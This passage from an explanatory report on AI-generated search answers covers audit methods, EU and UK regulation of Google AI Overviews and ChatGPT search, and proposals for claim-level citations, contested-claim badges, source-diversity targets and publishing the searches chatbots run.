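| Automated queries | Misses history and connected accounts | Can imitate almost any country | Records the real results page, but not the steps behind it | Easy to repeat with the same queries |
| APIs | Includes only the history that researchers supply | Depends on the researchers' settings | Instructions and search behavior can differ from the chatbot's | Companies replace models often |
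| Browser extensions | Records what signed-in people see | Only where volunteers live | Real pages, but usually on computers and not in phone apps | Covers only the weeks of the study |
| Data donation | Includes earlier conversations | Only where donors live | Real conversations, but not the screen layout | Goes back years, across many versions of the product |

Browser extensions and donated data record personalized answers, but they do not show what personalization changed because they do not record what the same person would have seen without it. For comparison, an extension could send each volunteer's question from a clean browser at the same moment. It would have to do so several times, because answers can also differ by chance.

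Where a search is run can matter as much as the question asked. Google did not launch AI Overviews in France until July 22, 2026, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). An audit run from Paris could have studied them in August but not in June.

Google also changes which searches trigger AI Overviews without explaining why. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes searches the German nonprofit ran in September 2025, in which several AI Overviews still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. In later tests, Overviews on politics were less common. AlgorithmWatch had joined a complaint to the German regulator in the meantime, but could not tell whether the complaint had caused the change.

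Repeating identical queries is the best way to detect such changes, and it exposed the jump in AI answers about Covid. But the number of queries limits how small a change researchers can see. Aral and colleagues had 74 Covid queries, and 66 percent of them brought up an AI Overview. If those queries were a random sample of searches on the topic, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 74) ≈ 0.11

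or 11 percentage points either way. That is good enough to detect so large a jump, but it would be hard to estimate a shift of five points. Cutting the margin to three points would take about 960 queries on that topic alone.

Aral and colleagues want governments to pay for recurring audits with published methods, and compare these audits to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. The list of queries, like the basket, would need updating. A fixed list shows changes at Google, but after a few years it may no longer resemble what people ask. Aral and colleagues also suggest legal protection for researchers and special interfaces for auditing, because companies' terms of use can restrict automated queries.

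### The EU's Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must pay for independent audits, and it must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections, public security and fundamental rights.

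In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. They point out that the DSA names media pluralism among the risks, and argue that OpenAI should therefore examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. They had argued for the designation three years earlier. The Commission has not yet shown how it will apply the rules to a chatbot.

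One open question is whether the duties cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Most exchanges with ChatGPT involve no search, so a risk assessment limited to search could leave them out. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat may count as a "related system", which the assessment would have to include.

Google Search already has these duties. MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* reports that Google submitted a risk assessment for AI Overviews before their European launch and that the Commission was reviewing it. In April 2026, Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission to formally assess AI Overviews and AI Mode after a complaint from newspaper publishers, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026).

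Article 40(4) of the DSA also lets approved researchers request a company's internal records to study systemic risks. This right took effect in October 2025, 20 months late. AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests, for figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. Those figures could show whether the drop in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured among Americans on desktop computers also occurs in Germany. Researchers would have to request separate records to learn which queries Google writes and which pages it passes over.

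Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface, and researchers do not need the same approval to use it. The rule is easy to apply to public posts on Reddit but less clear for ChatGPT, where most answers appear only to the person who asked.

The DSA does not set a minimum number of sources or viewpoints. A company that cites three newspapers and one that cites ten could both comply if they assess the risks properly and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

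### Competition cases and publisher opt-outs

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a separate investigation under competition law. Its main concerns, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), are that Google may have used publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or letting them refuse, and that its access to such material may put rival AI developers at a disadvantage. The investigation also covers YouTube videos. It has no deadline, and a fine could reach 10 percent of Google's worldwide annual revenue, according to the Associated Press' *Google facing a new antitrust probe in Europe* (2025).

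Google has since begun to offer publishers an opt-out from its AI features. The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with replies due on August 28, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). In October, five French publishing groups added their own complaint. They say publishers depend on Google for readers, while Google uses their articles to write answers that replace visits. Their public statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders cannot yet judge the evidence.

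The UK has gone further. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated June 3, 2026, sets out Google's obligations to publishers, most of which took effect on December 3. Google must let publishers keep their content out of its AI answers and out of the training of its AI models. It must not lower their ranking in ordinary search results for opting out, or get around their choice by obtaining the same content elsewhere. Publishers must be able to exclude whole sections of a website now and single pages starting in March 2027. Google must also give them detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features. The rules apply to what people in the UK see, though Google has said it will offer its controls worldwide.

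If a newspaper opts its article on phone bans out of AI Overviews, Google can still write an Overview from other sources and place it above the newspaper's link. The newspaper could still lose readers to the Overview, and it would also give up any visits from a link in the answer. A single publisher therefore has little to gain by opting out, but a large group that opted out together could gain bargaining power by making the answers noticeably worse. The CMA expects the controls to strengthen publishers' negotiating position.

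If many publishers opted out permanently, AI answers would include fewer professional sources, as has already happened with Gemini. Independent sites, or more pages written to attract AI systems, could replace them. The opt-out protects publishers' control over their work but could reduce source diversity.

Turkey's competition authority has taken a similar approach. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an October 8 interim order requires Google to treat news publishers equally, reflect the economic value of their content, and let them decide about AI use without losing visibility elsewhere on Google. The announcement gives no deadline or technical method. The authority had also looked into whether Google treats publishers differently when it selects or licenses their content for AI answers. Any such difference would directly affect which newspapers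 people see.

### Which rules affect what users see

| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| DSA duties for Google Search | In force | Risks to users and society, including media pluralism |
| DSA duties for ChatGPT | Apply from January 2027 | Same |
| EU competition inquiry into Google's AI features | Open | Payment, publishers' control and competition |
| UK publisher opt-outs | In force, except for single pages | Publishers' control and bargaining power |
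| UK rules on attribution | In force | What users see |
| UK fair-ranking rules | Imposed in June 2026 | Competition and which sites users see |
| UK choice screen | Proposed | Which search service people use |
| Turkish interim order | Adopted in October 2026 | Payment and publishers' control |

The UK rules on attribution deal most directly with how an answer is designed. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give users an obvious way to reach it. In doing so, it must consider source diversity, among other factors, but the notice sets no target. Google must also explain how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI features. That explanation would help outside auditors, but they would need the underlying answers to check it.

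The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. This could affect which sites appear, but objective criteria can still produce a narrow selection. For example, a system that always picks the most popular page applies the same rule to every site but rarely cites small ones.

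In July 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* that Google ranks its own services, such as price comparison and flight search, more favorably than is allowed under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the market power of large platforms. The finding does not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

The UK's proposed choice screen would offer people on Android phones and the Chrome browser up to 12 search services, including AI assistants (Rijo, 2026, *CMA would put AI assistants on a 12-slot Google choice screen*). More choice could widen the range of sites the population reads, because the engines behind the chatbots favor different sites, but each person might still use only one service.

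### Claim-level citations

Aral and colleagues propose that every significant claim in an AI answer should link to the exact passage that supports it, which would make errors much easier to find. A customer who read that the attorney general was suing Wolf River Electric could have clicked on that sentence and found nothing to support it.

The links would have to be right, because even invalid links raise trust. A system would need to verify each link before showing it, which takes computing power. Aral and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 billion Google searches a day. If half of them produced an AI Overview with 12 claims, Google would have to check

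16 billion × 0.5 × 12 = 96 billion claims a day

Google could reuse answers to common questions and check only medical, legal and political claims at first, so the cost is a reason to start small rather than to reject the proposal.

Companies could also game claim-level citations by writing short, quotable sentences that are easy to match with a claim, which would put a careful report that spreads its reasoning over three pages at a disadvantage. The citations would not reveal omissions either. An answer could support every sentence in favor of phone bans with a perfect quotation and never mention studies that found no effect.

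### Marks for contested claims

Another proposal is to put a badge on claims about which reputable sources disagree. The obvious objection is false balance, since a badge could make a settled question look open. The rule for awarding it matters a great deal. Suppose that an answer draws on nine sources, and that each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to contradict a well-established claim because it is outdated, badly written or misread by the software. If one contradiction is enough, the chance of a false badge is

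1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

If the rule requires two contradictions, the figure falls to about 7 percent. But the stricter rule would also miss a sound minority view that only one of the nine sources holds.

Better badges would show who disagrees and why. A parent learns more from "Two of three research reviews found no effect on grades" than from "contested". The longer label also partly answers Shah and Bender's objection that readers need to know how well supported each view is. But it requires the system to judge which reviews are reliable, and companies may prefer not to do that publicly.

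Users may not mind the extra detail, since people in Leung and Urminsky's experiment found answers with several perspectives just as useful. Aral and colleagues also recommend highlighting uncertain claims, although similar highlighting lowered trust in Li and Aral's experiment. Lower trust could help a reader who was about to believe an error, but it is a commercial risk for the company deciding whether to adopt the feature.

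### Diversity targets

Aral and colleagues also want companies to adopt quotas for reliable sources and set diversity goals for each topic, so that answers do not rely on the same few sites. For public health, civic information and emergencies, they suggest that regulators consider requiring a minimum number of diverse links that users can see without scrolling.

Targets of this kind are easy to game if they count websites. If an answer cited five sites from the Pravda network, its effective number of sources would be 5 by website but 1 by owner. A regulator could count owners instead, but would need to know who owns each site, and people who run disinformation networks have good reason to hide that.

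A quota also measures the wrong thing for some questions. If a river is about to flood, residents need the official evacuation order, and four more links could delay them. On a disputed policy, five newspapers with five different owners may all take the same position. A target for viewpoints would address that, but someone would have to decide which positions are legitimate, and governments have an interest in the result. Asking companies to publish their diversity figures would avoid some of these problems, because critics could argue over the numbers without a regulator dictating the content of answers.

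### Publishing the searches

Aral and colleagues want companies to report every quarter how often AI answers appear, how many sources they cite and how often people click. Their list leaves out the rewritten queries, which are the best evidence of whether a system kept, removed or reversed the slant of a question. These queries already exist, so showing them would take little work.

Privacy is a serious objection to publishing chatbots' search queries in bulk. Chatbots take many of their search terms from the conversation, so a search for "phone ban medical exemptions type 1 diabetes" might reveal a child's illness, especially next to other queries from the same person. Removing names would not always prevent this. But privacy is no reason to hide the queries from the person who asked, since she already knows what she told the chatbot. Companies could show her the queries below the answer,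 let approved researchers study full logs in a secure setting, and give the public only summary statistics, such as the share of slanted questions that led to at least one search for opposing evidence.

Marketers would also write pages to match published queries, as they already do with estimates from firms like Peec AI. But open data would give small publishers and researchers information that only paying clients get now.

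Most users would probably ignore the list of queries, as they ignore most links. A few would read it and could include the queries in a complaint to a newspaper or regulator. The parent who saw just the case for banning phones could show that the chatbot had searched only for "evidence for school phone ban".
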